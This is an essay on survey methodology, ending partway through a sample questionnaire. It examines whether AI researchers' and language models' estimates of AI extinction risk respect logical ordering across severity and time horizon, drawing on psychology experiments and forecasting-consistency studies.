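In AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ, Grace calls it a robust finding that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% chance of something like extinction, because all four questions had medians of 5% or 10%. She also relies on the order rule, since presumably people who give 5% for the next hundred years would give at least 5% for all time, and people who give 5% for one cause would give at least 5% for all causes together.

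That last step assumes that respondents are coherent across questions. By the same reasoning, a median of 10% for loss of control implies a median of at least 10% for AI risk in general, but the people who answered the general question had a median of 5%. This is the only check on the assumption that the survey allows, and the result contradicts it. The discrepancy is smaller than it looks, because medians jump between round numbers, and it doesn't undermine Grace's conclusion, because she claims only 5%.

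The opposing reading is that questions that mean different things should get different answers. If a time limit or a specific cause makes little difference, perhaps the answers express worry, and 5% is what a worried but moderate person writes down. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's essay took the inconsistencies to show "emotional affiliation" with one camp or another. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully.

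Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Grace uses this to answer the charge that worried researchers were overrepresented in the survey, and it is a good answer. But the same result would be expected if people can arrive at 5% without thinking. Those who had thought about these impacts a lot had a median of 9%, so thinking may make some difference, or worried people may think about them more.

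Researchers' answers varied with the wording of the question. They were clearly higher when the question mentioned loss of control, and higher for the extinction questions than for the one about extremely bad outcomes. These are the two clearest differences in the data, and both seem to go in the wrong direction, which is a problem for Grace. Her claim that the typical researcher would not call the risk negligible is well supported. The survey gives much less support for treating 5%, 10% or 16% as a measurement of what researchers believe about a particular event.

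To separate the two readings, a survey would need to change the question in a way that should greatly alter a considered answer. A limit of one hundred years is a poor choice, because careful and careless respondents may both answer almost as they would without it. A limit of two years would be better, because few people who give 5% for the century can think that nearly all of that risk falls in the first two years. If the group asked about two years also had a median near 5%, it would be hard to call the answers robust. A median below 1% would greatly weaken the case that the answers are insensitive.

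The 2023 data allow a weaker version of this test, because 1,714 respondents also said when they expect HLMI. People who expect it late should give lower answers to the hundred-year wording than to the general one, while people who expect it soon should give nearly the same answers to both. The quarter of respondents who expect HLMI latest would include roughly 210 who saw the general wording and 105 who saw the hundred-year one. The standard error would be about 2.7 points, so the test could detect a fall of 8 points but not one of 2 or 3.

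Repeating the survey would also help, and AI Impacts did so in 2024. In July 2025, Grace wrote in reply to a forum question, AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that the results should be out soon, and the FAQ repeated this in October. They do not seem to have been published by early December 2026. If the new round used the same wordings with a similar number of people, combining the two years would cut the standard error of the horizon comparison from 1.1 points to about 0.8. A true difference of 1.8 points would then be statistically significant about two times in three.

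## Why might a person answer differently when asked one question or several?

Each researcher in the AI Impacts survey saw only one of the three extinction questions. Someone who had seen the general question next to the one about loss of control might have noticed that the event in the first question includes the event in the second, and changed her answers accordingly. One could regard the changed answers as her considered opinion or as an effect of the questionnaire.

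A person who is asked a single question, such as one about risk "by 2100", has to think of alternatives like "by 2050" herself. A between-subject test therefore shows whether people's unprompted judgments depend on severity or horizon. A person who is asked both questions can see the contrast, and a within-subject test shows whether she then applies the order rule.

### One option at a time, or two side by side

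Psychologists first studied this difference in people's preferences. In *Preference reversals between joint and separate evaluations of options*, Hsee, Loewenstein, Blount and colleagues (1999) use "joint evaluation" for seeing several options together and comparing them, and "separate evaluation" for judging each option in isolation. Preferences can reverse between the two. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) describe a study of two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged only one candidate thought better of the first, while people who compared the two preferred the second.

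Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, explains such reversals by how hard an attribute is to judge on its own. Few people know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot for a district, but most have a view on drunk driving, so the number of jobs affects their judgment only when they can compare it with another number. Hsee (1998) found that the less valuable of two options can even look better when people judge each alone. People who saw only one serving of ice cream valued 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup more highly than 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, but people who saw both did not.

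*General Evaluability Theory*, a 2010 paper by Hsee and Jiao Zhang, extends the idea. In their theory, people respond more to a quantity when they have something to compare it with, knowledge of the subject, or an inborn sense of the scale, as they have for temperature. Someone who answers a single question about AI extinction by 2100 probably lacks all three, so the theory predicts a weak response to the date. It also predicts that knowledgeable people will respond more even without a comparison, which fits the superforecasters' answers about Syria.

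Probability judgments show a similar pattern. A base rate is how common something is in general, such as the share of engineers in a group from which a researcher picks someone at random. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, point out that base rates hardly affect people's probability judgments when each person sees only one, but have a large effect when each person sees several. Researchers therefore reached opposite conclusions about whether people ignore base rates, depending on which design they used.

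### Why time is easy to overlook

The experiment closest to a question about horizons is in *The Fragility of Time* (Ebert and Prelec, 2007). It asked 309 people what sum today would be as attractive as an $80 prize that they would receive in a day, a week, a month, three months or a year. Some people saw only one of the delays and others saw all five. To describe the answers, Ebert and Prelec use the formula

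f(t) = exp(−(a × t)^b)

where f(t) is the share of its value that a prize keeps after a delay of t. The number a measures impatience and b measures sensitivity to time. If b is 1, value falls by the same percentage in every period, as with compound interest. As b approaches zero, the length of the delay stops mattering and every future prize gets the same discount.

Suppose a is 0.5 per year. With b = 1, a person values $80 in six months at about $62, and $80 in eight years at about $1.50. With b = 0.5, the figures are $49 and $11. Lower sensitivity reduces the near value and raises the far one, bringing them closer together.

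People who saw all five delays were more sensitive to delay than those who saw only one. They discounted the near future less and the far future more. In the other experiments, telling people to attend to time also increased this sensitivity, and time pressure reduced it. When Ebert and Prelec used the methods that had increased attention to time to draw attention to the amount of money instead, the methods had little effect. People seem to notice the amount anyway.

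None of these people estimated a probability, but the same formula can describe one. If f(t) is the probability that humanity survives to time t, then b = 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower b means that most of the risk comes early. If survey respondents treat dates in a risk question as these people treated delays, showing them several dates together should lower their estimates for near dates and raise those for distant ones. An AI survey could test this cheaply by giving some people one date and others five.

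Seeing questions together can also distort answers. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that people who compare options side by side can mispredict how they will feel about the one they choose, because they will experience it alone. Similarly, a respondent who sees a question about 2050 above one about 2100 may give the difference between the dates more weight than she would after thinking carefully about AI.

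### Is 9 larger than 221?

In 1999, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum raised a different problem. Comparing groups can produce a difference that no individual believes in. He asked people to rate the size of a number from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). One group rated 9 and another rated 221, and 9 got the higher rating. Birnbaum argued that 9 seems large because it makes people think of single-digit numbers, while 221 seems small because it makes them think of three-digit numbers. If so, the two groups used the same scale to mean different things.

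That explanation turned out to be wrong for this example. In *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) replicated Birnbaum's result on his scale, with average ratings of 6.1 for the number 9 and 4.5 for 221. The order reversed when people used an unnumbered slider (2.6 for 9 and 3.8 for 221), and also when they used a scale from 1 to 1,000. On Birnbaum's scale, more than half of the people rating 9 answered "9", presumably because they confused the numbers on the scale with the numbers they were judging.

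His general warning still holds, because Leong and colleagues found two better examples with the slider. People rated 9 larger than 009 (2.4 against 1.9), and −2 larger than 2 (2.4 against 1.6). The leading zeros make people think of three-digit numbers as the comparison, and the minus sign makes them think of negative numbers.

In AI surveys, comparing different people's answers is most likely to mislead when they answer in words. One person might call a 5% chance of extinction "fairly likely" because she is comparing it with an asteroid strike, while another calls a 5% chance of a serious AI accident "very unlikely" because he is comparing it with car crashes. The survey would then seem to show that people think extinction is more likely than a serious accident. Percentages are safer because 5% is the same probability whatever the event, as long as respondents don't just use it to mean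 "a bit".

### When seeing both questions doesn't help

Researchers can test the Linda problem indirectly, by asking some people about "bank teller" and others about "feminist bank teller", or directly, by asking the same people about both. The problem became famous because many people judge "feminist bank teller" more likely than "bank teller" even in the direct test.

Lambdin and Shaffer gave 89 students two pairs of lotteries in which the colour of a marble determined the prize. In the first pair, one lottery paid at least as much as the other for every colour, and 96% of students chose it. The second pair contained the same two lotteries, but with colours merged where they paid the same amount, which made the better lottery harder to recognise. Only 33% chose it. Seeing the easy pair first did not help students with the hard one. The published counts imply that 12 of the 45 students who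 started with the easy pair chose the better lottery in the hard pair, compared with 17 of the 44 who started with the hard pair.

A within-subject test therefore depends on how easily people can see that one event is nested in the other. This is very easy to see with extinction "by 2050" and "by 2100". It is much harder with "future AI advances" and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and some people would probably rate the second higher even with both on one page.

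### Cues to what the researcher wants

The usual objection to asking several questions is that respondents work out the purpose of the study and give the answers they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. A respondent who sees two dates might give a higher risk estimate for the later one because she can tell that the researcher is checking for a difference, even though she has no opinion about either date.

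Lambdin and Shaffer tested how easily people can work out what a within-subject experiment is testing. They showed 72 psychology students within-subject versions of three well-known experiments and asked them to guess each hypothesis. Even with very lenient marking, only 3%, 7% and 32% guessed correctly. Specialists overestimated how transparent the experiments were. More than half of the 46 members of a decision-research society who rated them called one experiment completely transparent, although only 7% of the students had guessed its hypothesis.

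This is weaker reassurance for AI surveys than it seems, because the purpose of all three experiments was hard to guess. The students also saw a simple made-up example, in which a man either does or doesn't offer them a free drink before trying to sell them a raffle ticket, and 88% guessed its purpose. Two questions that differ only in a date are surely more like the raffle example than the lottery ones.

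Whether the cue does harm is less clear. If the page makes a person notice the order rule and she raises her answer for 2100, she has corrected a mistake, and the correction is valid even though the page prompted it. But if she only picks a gap that looks reasonable, its size is weak evidence of how much risk she sees after 2050.

### How the first answer affects the second

Carry-over is the effect of an earlier question on a later answer. In *Within-Subjects Designs*, Greenwald (1976) lists it with practice and sensitisation among the reasons critics distrust within-subject designs. But he adds that people in between-subject designs, who see only one version, also answer in a particular context.

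Lambdin and Shaffer's data contain a large carry-over effect that they don't discuss. Their students chose between a safe and a risky plan against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One question described the plans by how many people would be saved, and the other by how many would die. Among first answers, 76% chose the safe plan in the "saved" version and 27% in the "die" version. With first and second answers combined, the figures are 62% and 34%, and Lambdin and Shaffer conclude that both analyses agree. But their counts show that among second answers alone, the figures are 48% (21 of 44) in the "saved" version and 40% (18 of 45) in the "die" version, so the gap shrank from 49 points to 8. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

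Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out what carry-over does to an average. Suppose half the respondents answer about 2050 and then 2100, while the other half answer in the reverse order. Let τ be the average amount by which answers for 2100 exceed answers for 2050 when each question comes first. Let δ be the average carry-over onto second answers about 2100, minus the average carry-over onto second answers about 2050. The estimated effect of the date is then:

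- τ from first answers only
- τ + δ from second answers only
- τ + δ/2 from both together

If τ is 3 points, and seeing the other date first raises answers about 2100 by 2 points and lowers answers about 2050 by 2 points, then δ is 4 points. The estimated effect is 3 points from first answers, 7 from second answers, and 5 from both combined. If the first question instead makes everyone more worried and adds 2 points to whichever answer comes second, δ is zero and the combined estimate is correct, because carry-over distorts that estimate only if it differs between the two orders.

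Researchers often test for such a carry-over difference and combine the answers if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test is weak. They used data from 453 people who had rated government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor" on a three-point scale. The wording changed the ratings by about 0.28 points. When Liu and Zhang added an artificial carry-over difference of 0.2 points, the test didn't detect it.

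Even so, they recommend within-subject experiments, because the gain in precision is large. In the same data, the standard error was 0.070 using first answers alone and 0.033 using both answers. To get that precision from first answers alone, the researchers would have needed about four and a half times as many people.

*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs across six studies and found that asking people more than once mostly gave the same results as asking once. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) found a modest difference in a much larger test, which ran six political experiments on each of three samples, with 13,163 people in all. Asking repeatedly shrank the effects by 20% on average (95% interval 11.5 to 28.5%) and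 roughly halved the standard errors. In the three experiments where each person saw both wordings, the estimated shrinkage was 15%, which chance could explain. A later version of the work, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, still recommends repeated measures for many purposes.

Repeated questions shrank differences here, while showing several delays together made people more sensitive to time. A plausible explanation is that people who see two questions adjust their answers to fit the relation they think is right. "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" mean much the same thing, so a person who sees both has a reason to treat them alike, and the effect of that wording fell by 20 to 33% in the three samples. Only one of the six experiments varied a physical quantity: the distance to an opioid clinic, which was either a quarter of a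 mile or two miles. The effect of distance rose by 77% in one sample and changed little in the other two. This is weak support for an explanation that came after the data. But if it is right, showing people two dates should widen the gap between their answers, and the 20% figure is a poor guide to AI surveys.

In this literature, "bias" means any change in a person's answer caused by seeing a second wording. Jordan and colleagues treat that change as an error because they want to know how people respond to one wording. A researcher testing whether people apply the order rule when they can see that it applies is trying to measure that change.

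### Sensible differences around an arbitrary level

The most serious problem for within-subject tests is that people can give sensibly ordered answers to a series of questions without having had any prior opinion. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness. In their first experiment, 55 business students wrote down whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

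Another experiment amounts to both a between-subject and a within-subject test on the same people. Ninety students heard an unpleasant noise and named the payments they would need to hear it again for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Half started with the shortest duration and half with the longest.

| Comparison | 100 seconds | 600 seconds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers (different people) | $3.78 | $5.16 | 1.4 |
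| Last answers (different people) | $2.01 | $7.15 | 3.6 |
| Same people, shortest noise first | $3.78 | $7.15 | 1.9 |
| Same people, longest noise first | $2.01 | $5.16 | 2.6 |

One group first said how much money they wanted for listening to a short noise, and the other group did the same for a noise six times as long. The second group asked for only 1.4 times as much, because people had little idea what the noise was worth and both groups named a middling sum. After that, both groups adjusted sensibly for length, so those who had started with the short noise asked for far more than the others for the same noise. For the 300-second noise, which both groups priced second, they asked for $5.56, while the others asked for $3.65.

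Social security numbers influenced these prices too. Both groups of students asked for more when the noise was longer, but those with high digits wanted $5.76 on average and those with low digits wanted $3.55. Anyone who looked only at how each student's prices rose with duration would have thought the students knew what they wanted. Economists have known of a similar problem since 1962, when Gary Becker showed that even shoppers who choose at random will buy less of something on average when its price rises.

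A survey respondent could do the same with AI risk. Suppose she has no settled view, has just read a headline with the number 5 in it, and says 5% for extinction by 2050. When the next question mentions 2100, she says 8%. With a different headline, she might have said 30% and 45%. Both pairs are consistent with the order rule, and in each the estimate rises with the horizon. The experiments show that arbitrary answers can still be orderly, so orderly answers aren't evidence that a respondent's estimates aren't arbitrary. But the experiments involved small groups of students and prices instead of probabilities, so they don't show that AI risk estimates are arbitrary in this way.

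### Internal and external scope tests

Economists who study what people would pay for public goods call a between-subject scope test, such as the bird study, an external test, and a within-subject one an internal test.

It makes sense to distinguish internal from external tests, because an internal test is easier to pass. Once a respondent has offered $25 to save 2,000 birds, a question about 200,000 strongly suggests a higher figure. The noise experiment shows how much the choice of test can matter. The students would easily pass an internal test. They would also pass an external test in the narrow sense that the difference between $3.78 and $5.16 was too large to attribute to chance. But few people would call that an adequate response to a sixfold difference in duration.

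### What a pass or a failure means for an AI risk estimate

A survey can run both within-subject and between-subject tests on the same people by asking about 2050 and 2100 in random order and analysing the first answers separately, as Lambdin and Shaffer recommend.

If first answers are clearly higher for 2100 than for 2050, at least some people took the date into account without prompting, and it is fair to report their estimates as being about that date, though they may not have given it enough weight. If first answers are the same for both dates, "5% by 2100" may mean "5% at some point", unless there is a good reason to think respondents expect almost no risk after 2050. Even if it does mean "5% at some point", the 5% doesn't necessarily express worry.

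If a person's two estimates follow the order rule, that is no evidence that either is accurate. If they break the rule, and she understood the questions as the researcher did, at least one must be wrong. This is the strongest conclusion either design allows, but it applies only to her and doesn't show which estimate to reject.

Many AI surveys may well find that people ignore the date when they see only one and respond sensibly when they see two. This would suggest that respondents can reason about the time horizon but don't do so unprompted, and their paired answers would be the better guide to how they divide the risk between periods. There is some evidence that people's relative judgments are more stable than their individual estimates. When Ariely and colleagues gave people a starting figure of 10 or 50 cents, the higher figure raised the prices they asked for listening to a noise, but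 the ratio of a person's price for a long noise to her price for a short one stayed about the same. If probabilities behave similarly, a researcher could put some trust in a respondent's claim that extinction is twice as likely by 2100 as by 2050, but much less in whether she says 5% and 10% or 1% and 2%.

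## How should a within-subject consistency check be built?

A workable check asks each respondent for the probability of four events that combine two severities with two horizons: AI kills everyone by 2050, AI kills everyone by 2100, AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. A few control questions help the researcher tell a real inconsistency from a slip. The difficulty is mostly in wording and ordering the questions.

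### Events that really nest

Suppose a survey asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100 and how likely humans are to lose control of AI by 2100, and a respondent answers 5% and 3%. No pair of answers to these questions can break the order rule, because neither event includes the other. A terrorist could use an obedient AI system to design a pathogen that kills everyone, which would be extinction without a loss of control, and humans could lose control of AI and survive. To repair the pair, the researcher could ask about extinction by 2100 and about extinction by 2100 that results from humans losing control of AI.

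An outcome can count as "AI causes human extinction" without counting as "AI kills at least 800 million people within five years". For example, an extinction spread evenly over a century would kill roughly 400 million people in every five years. This fault is harder to spot than others because the second event looks like a milder version of the first.

A practical way to test a pair of questions is to ask a few colleagues to describe a future in which the narrower event happens and the wider one doesn't. If anyone can, the pair needs rewriting. The safest way to write a pair is to copy the whole question and change only the date or only the death toll, so that the cause and the definitions stay the same.

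Respondents can still misread a logically sound pair of questions. Next to a question about AI killing everyone, "at least a tenth of humanity" may sound like "a tenth, but not everyone", and on that reading it is coherent to give a higher probability to the death of everyone. Adding "possibly everyone" to the milder question removes the ambiguity, but it also mentions extinction to people who would otherwise have pictured a smaller disaster. That drawback seems acceptable, because a reversed pair of answers is weak evidence of inconsistency if the respondent may have misread the questions. A comprehension question at the end of the survey, when it can no longer influence the probabilities, can identify respondents who did.

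### Which pairs to compare

Among the four events, two comparisons vary only the severity, two vary only the horizon, and the other two vary both. The order rule applies to one of these last two, because if AI kills everyone by 2050, it has also killed at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The rule doesn't apply to the other, which compares AI killing everyone by 2100 with AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. AI could kill everyone in 2080 without having killed a tenth by 2050, or kill a tenth in 2040 without ever killing everyone.

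If a respondent answers all four questions, the crossed pair adds nothing to the count of violations. If her answers rise from everyone by 2050 to everyone by 2100, and again to a tenth by 2100, the crossed pair must also be in order. Any four answers that pass the four simple comparisons are coherent. For example, if she answers 2, 5, 4 and 10%, the events could happen in the first 2, 5, 4 and 10 of 100 equally likely futures in a row, so that each event happens only in futures where the events it implies also happen. The count of violations should therefore run from zero to four, with the crossed pair reported separately. The crossed pair is useful mainly for measuring sensitivity, because a considered opinion should usually show the largest gap there.

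### Order and spacing

Each respondent's first AI question should be one of the four, chosen at random, and nothing earlier in the survey should mention AI or ask for a probability by a date. The first answers then provide a between-subject test with four groups, and the full set of answers provides a within-subject test. Four fixed orders are enough for each event to come first for a quarter of respondents and to directly follow every other event equally often.

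The best spacing between the questions depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Mandel (2005), in *Are risk assessments of a terrorist attack coherent?*, and Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic coherence weighting for optimizing expert forecasts*, found that logically related estimates are more consistent when the questions are close together. For instance, people's probabilities for an event and for its opposite come closer to adding up to 100%. Researchers will therefore tend to find fewer inconsistencies if they put "by 2050" directly above "by 2100" than if they separate the two questions, and neither layout gives the true rate of inconsistency.

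The questions should appear on one page if the aim is to test whether people apply the order rule when they can see that it applies. To test whether their separate judgments happen to agree, the survey should show one question per page, prevent people from going back, and put unrelated questions in between. A stricter version splits the questions between two sessions a week or more apart, but some people will not return, and news about AI may change the minds of those who do. A researcher who can afford it could measure how much the spacing matters by randomly assigning half the sample to get the questions together and half to get them apart.

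### Three controls

People rarely give the same number twice, even when nothing has changed, so the survey should repeat each respondent's opening question word for word near the end. If answers rise by 2 points on average, the survey itself has probably made people more worried. The scatter of individual changes around that average is noise, and its size determines how many respondents the survey needs.

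If a question is repeated exactly, people may remember their earlier number and write it again. So the survey also needs a pair of questions that mean the same thing but are worded differently. For example, in a survey at the end of 2026, "by the end of 2050" and "within the next 24 years" describe the same period. Anyone who answers 4% to one and 9% to the other is being inconsistent, since she has no reason to have changed her mind about AI between the two questions.

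The last control is a comparison hazard, a danger whose risk plainly accumulates over time. A major earthquake is a good choice. Someone who thinks an earthquake has a 20% chance of killing a thousand people in California by the end of 2050, and who assumes a constant hazard, should give about 50% by the end of 2100:

1 − 0.8^(74/24) ≈ 0.50

The near-term probability should be modest, because an answer of 95% by 2050 leaves little room for a higher answer for 2100. A respondent who gives a higher earthquake estimate for 2100 but the same AI estimate for both dates has evidently noticed the dates, so inattention to dates doesn't explain her AI answers. If her earthquake estimates are also the same for both dates, she may not be paying attention to the dates.

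### Sorting the answers

Each nested pair of answers falls into one of four patterns. In each example, the first number is a respondent's probability that AI kills everyone by 2050, and the second is their probability that it does so by 2100.

| Pattern | Example | Breaks the order rule? | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 2%, 5% | No | A judgment about both periods, or a guess adjusted in the right direction |
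| Flat at zero | 0%, 0% | No | A belief that AI cannot do this, or rounding down from a small number |
| Flat above zero | 5%, 5% | No | A belief that all the risk comes early, or inattention to the date |
| Reversed | 8%, 5% | Yes | Incoherence, noise or a misreading |

The two flat patterns are worth separating, because someone who thinks AI could never kill everyone has to answer 0% for both dates and shouldn't be marked inconsistent for it.

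A respondent can show different patterns on different pairs, so it is better to report the patterns separately for severity and horizon than to label respondents.

The reworded pair shows how many reversals noise alone could produce. Suppose 11% of respondents give a higher number to "by the end of 2050" than to "within the next 24 years", and another 11% do the opposite. If everyone thought the two outcomes in a nested pair were equally likely, the same noise would reverse about 11% of those pairs too. Most people presumably think one is more likely, which should make accidental reversals rarer. Finding 11% of nested pairs reversed would therefore be little evidence of incoherence, while finding 30% would be strong evidence.

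Counting violations without counting flat answers can be badly misleading. *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences* describes a test for people called Consistency in Risk Perception. Participants rate how likely ten events are to happen to them in the next year and in the next five years. They can score up to 20 points: ten for pairs that differ in time frame, six for nested pairs such as dying in a terrorist attack and dying of any cause, and four for pairs of opposites such as having a car accident and being accident-free. Ties count as correct in the time-frame and nested pairs. A participant who answers 0% to all twenty questions therefore scores 16, and one who answers 50% throughout scores 20.

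One extra question can make many flat answers fail. The survey can ask, "If AI has not killed everyone by the end of 2050, how likely is it to do so by the end of 2100?" This is the hazard for the second period, and a coherent respondent's answers must satisfy:

P(by 2100) = P(by 2050) + (1 − P(by 2050)) × hazard

Someone who writes 5% for both dates must answer 0% to this question to be consistent. If she writes 5% again, her answers imply a 9.75% chance by 2100, which contradicts the 5% she gave for that date. The question draws attention to the second period, so it has to come after the four main questions.

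### How bad is a violation?

The simplest score counts how many of the four comparisons a respondent gets the wrong way round, but it gives 5.1% against 5% the same weight as 50% against 5%. Subtracting one estimate from the other accounts for the size of each reversal, so 8% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 is a violation of 3 percentage points. But subtraction gives the same score to a reversal between 55% and 50% as to one between 6% and 1%, and the second matters more because one estimate is six times the other.

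Log-odds correct for this. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the score is the difference between the log-odds of the two answers. But the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity, and surveys about AI extinction get many answers of 0%. Researchers can replace 0% with a small number such as 0.1%, but the scores depend heavily on the number they choose.

Another score comes from betting. Treat the respondent's probabilities as the prices at which she would buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if the event happens. At 8% for 2050 and 5% for 2100, a trader can sell her the 2050 ticket for 8 cents and buy the 2100 ticket from her for 5. If the event happens by 2050, both tickets pay and the payments cancel out. If it happens later, only the trader gets paid, and if it never happens, nobody does. She loses at least 3 cents whatever happens. (Nobody could collect on a bet about human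 extinction, of course, but the bets are only a way of measuring inconsistency.)

At fixed prices, the trader could repeat the bet forever. To get a finite score, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a hypothetical market where trading moves prices. A trader who moves a price from p to r receives ln(r/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't (negative amounts are losses). The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

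If a respondent gives 10% for the narrower event and 5% for the wider one, the trader does best by moving both prices to about 7.1%.

- If both events happen, he loses 34.19 cents on the narrower event and gains 35.12 cents on the wider one.
- If neither happens, he gains 3.17 cents and loses 2.24 cents.
- If only the wider event happens, he gains on both.

His guaranteed profit, and the respondent's sure loss, is 0.93 cents. For answers a and b to two questions that should have the same answer, Paleka and colleagues derive the general formula:

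sure loss in dollars = −2 × ln(√(a × b) + √((1 − a) × (1 − b)))

The formula also holds for a reversed nested pair. Nesting adds an outcome in which only the wider event happens, but the trader earns more in that case than in the others, so it doesn't lower his guaranteed profit.

| Narrower event, wider event | Points | Difference in log-odds | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 50% | 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 cents |
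| 10%, 5% | 5 | 0.75 | 0.93 cents |
| 6%, 1% | 5 | 1.84 | 2.18 cents |
| 0.6%, 0.1% | 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.21 cents |

The sure loss is a reasonable compromise. It penalizes a 5-point reversal more near zero but, unlike log-odds, doesn't heavily penalize a reversal between two tiny probabilities. It also works when an answer is 0%. For answers of 5% and 0%, the sure loss is 5.1 cents.

Its weak point is the threshold. Paleka and colleagues count a pair as a failure if the sure loss is at least 1 cent, which is about the score for giving 60% and 50% to the same event. That may suit election forecasts, but in an AI survey where most answers are 10% or less, someone could give extinction by 2050 twice the probability of extinction by 2100 and still pass. A better threshold would come from the reworded pair, for example the score that 95% of respondents stay below when the two questions mean the same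 thing.

### Language models as respondents

Researchers have run checks of this kind on language models. Unlike a person, a model can answer each question in a fresh conversation, so no earlier answer can affect a later one. The researcher can collect both answers of a pair from the same model, which a between-subject test of people never does. She can then ask all four questions in one conversation and see how much the model's answers change.

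*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. One of its checks resembles a horizon test, but uses quantities instead of probabilities. It asks 50 questions, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year, each for five years between 2025 and 2040. The forecasts should never fall as the year gets later, except for record times such as the men's 100 metres, which should never rise. GPT-4's forecasts departed strongly from this order on 16% of the questions and GPT-3.5-turbo's on 42%.

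The same work shows why a survey needs both an exact repeat and a reworded pair. When GPT-3.5-turbo answered four versions of a question that meant the same thing, its highest and lowest probabilities differed by more than 20 points about 30% of the time. When it answered one version four times, they differed by that much only 6% of the time. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from the wording rather than randomness, and could not have been detected with an exact repeat alone.

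Fluri and colleagues also asked for the probability that an event would not happen. GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to these questions included some very large consistency violations, many of them because it overlooked the "not" or gave the probability of the opposite event. Hurried respondents could easily make the same mistakes, which is a reason to leave negated questions out of an AI survey.

Paleka and colleagues tested the order rule on probabilities. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, used a language model to write logically related versions, and used a second model call to remove versions that lacked the intended relation. Each forecasting model then answered every question separately. For each type of check, most models answered 200 sets of questions based on markets and 300 based on news.

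OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, broke the order rule by more than the 1-cent threshold in 27% of the market pairs and 18% of the news pairs. On pairs that should have had equal answers, it failed 56% and 53% of the time. This gap doesn't show that the model was better at respecting order than at recognising equivalent questions, because a pair that should be equal can fail in two directions and a nested pair in only one. If o1-mini's errors on the equal pairs were split evenly between the two directions, it erred in each direction on about 28% of the market pairs and 27% of the news pairs. Its 27% failure rate on the nested market pairs is therefore about what one would expect if it had ignored which event was narrower. It did clearly better only on the nested news pairs. This comparison requires the equal pairs as a baseline, and it is rough because the two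 checks used different questions.

The events being forecast had already been decided, so Paleka and colleagues could also test whether more consistent models were more accurate. Across the models, failures of the order rule had a correlation of 0.51 with forecasting error on the market questions and 0.21 on the news questions. The correlations were highest, at 0.92 and 0.71, for the check that the probability of one event, multiplied by the probability of a second event given the first, equals the probability of both. The question about the hazard after 2050 tests a similar relation, which is another reason to include it. But the sample of models was small, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting one model's forecasts to satisfy a particular check did not reliably improve its accuracy.

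None of these questions was about AI extinction. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers about it in November 2026, using the general wording from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0 to 70% for the researchers.

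Kauk's results show that a test of whether models respond to severity or horizon would be cheap but would need repeated runs. They can't show whether the models do respond, because Kauk used only one wording. Every model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, for a total of 3,330 calls costing about $35. Lasting differences between models and settings accounted for only 54% of the variation in single answers, and the rest came from chance differences between runs. Averaging five runs raised the share from lasting differences to 85%. These figures imply that a single answer typically differs from the model's long-run average by about 4 points. If a model's averages were 8% for 2050 and 10% for 2100, the 2050 answer would be higher by chance in roughly a third of pairs of single answers.

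A repeat of the study with several wordings should also change the prompt so that it contains only the question, which would make a severity or horizon test cleaner. After the extinction question, Kauk's message asked for the most likely cause and described four candidates, including AI systems that escape human control, so the models read these descriptions before answering. The researchers who answered the general wording had no such list, and those whose question mentioned loss of control gave higher estimates.

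Using a fresh conversation for each question prevents carry-over between questions but doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Kauk notes that the survey question and its published results may have been part of the training data, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. A model may have seen many published figures for "extinction from AI" and few for "at least a tenth of humanity by 2050". Its answers could then differ because it can repeat a published figure for one question but not the other. Because many models share training data, 241 models also provide much less evidence than 241 independent respondents would.

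### A sample questionnaire

This version suits an online survey of people conducted at the end of 2026. Each question has its own page, and respondents cannot go back. They type a percentage from 0 to 100, which can include decimals. Each page with a question about AI has a note explaining that "AI kills" includes deaths that people cause by using AI.

The four main questions are:

- **A.** How likely is it that AI will have killed everyone by the end of 2050?
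- **B.** How likely is it that AI will have killed everyone by the end of 2100?
- **C.** How likely is it that AI will have killed at least a tenth of humanity, possibly everyone, by the end of 2050?
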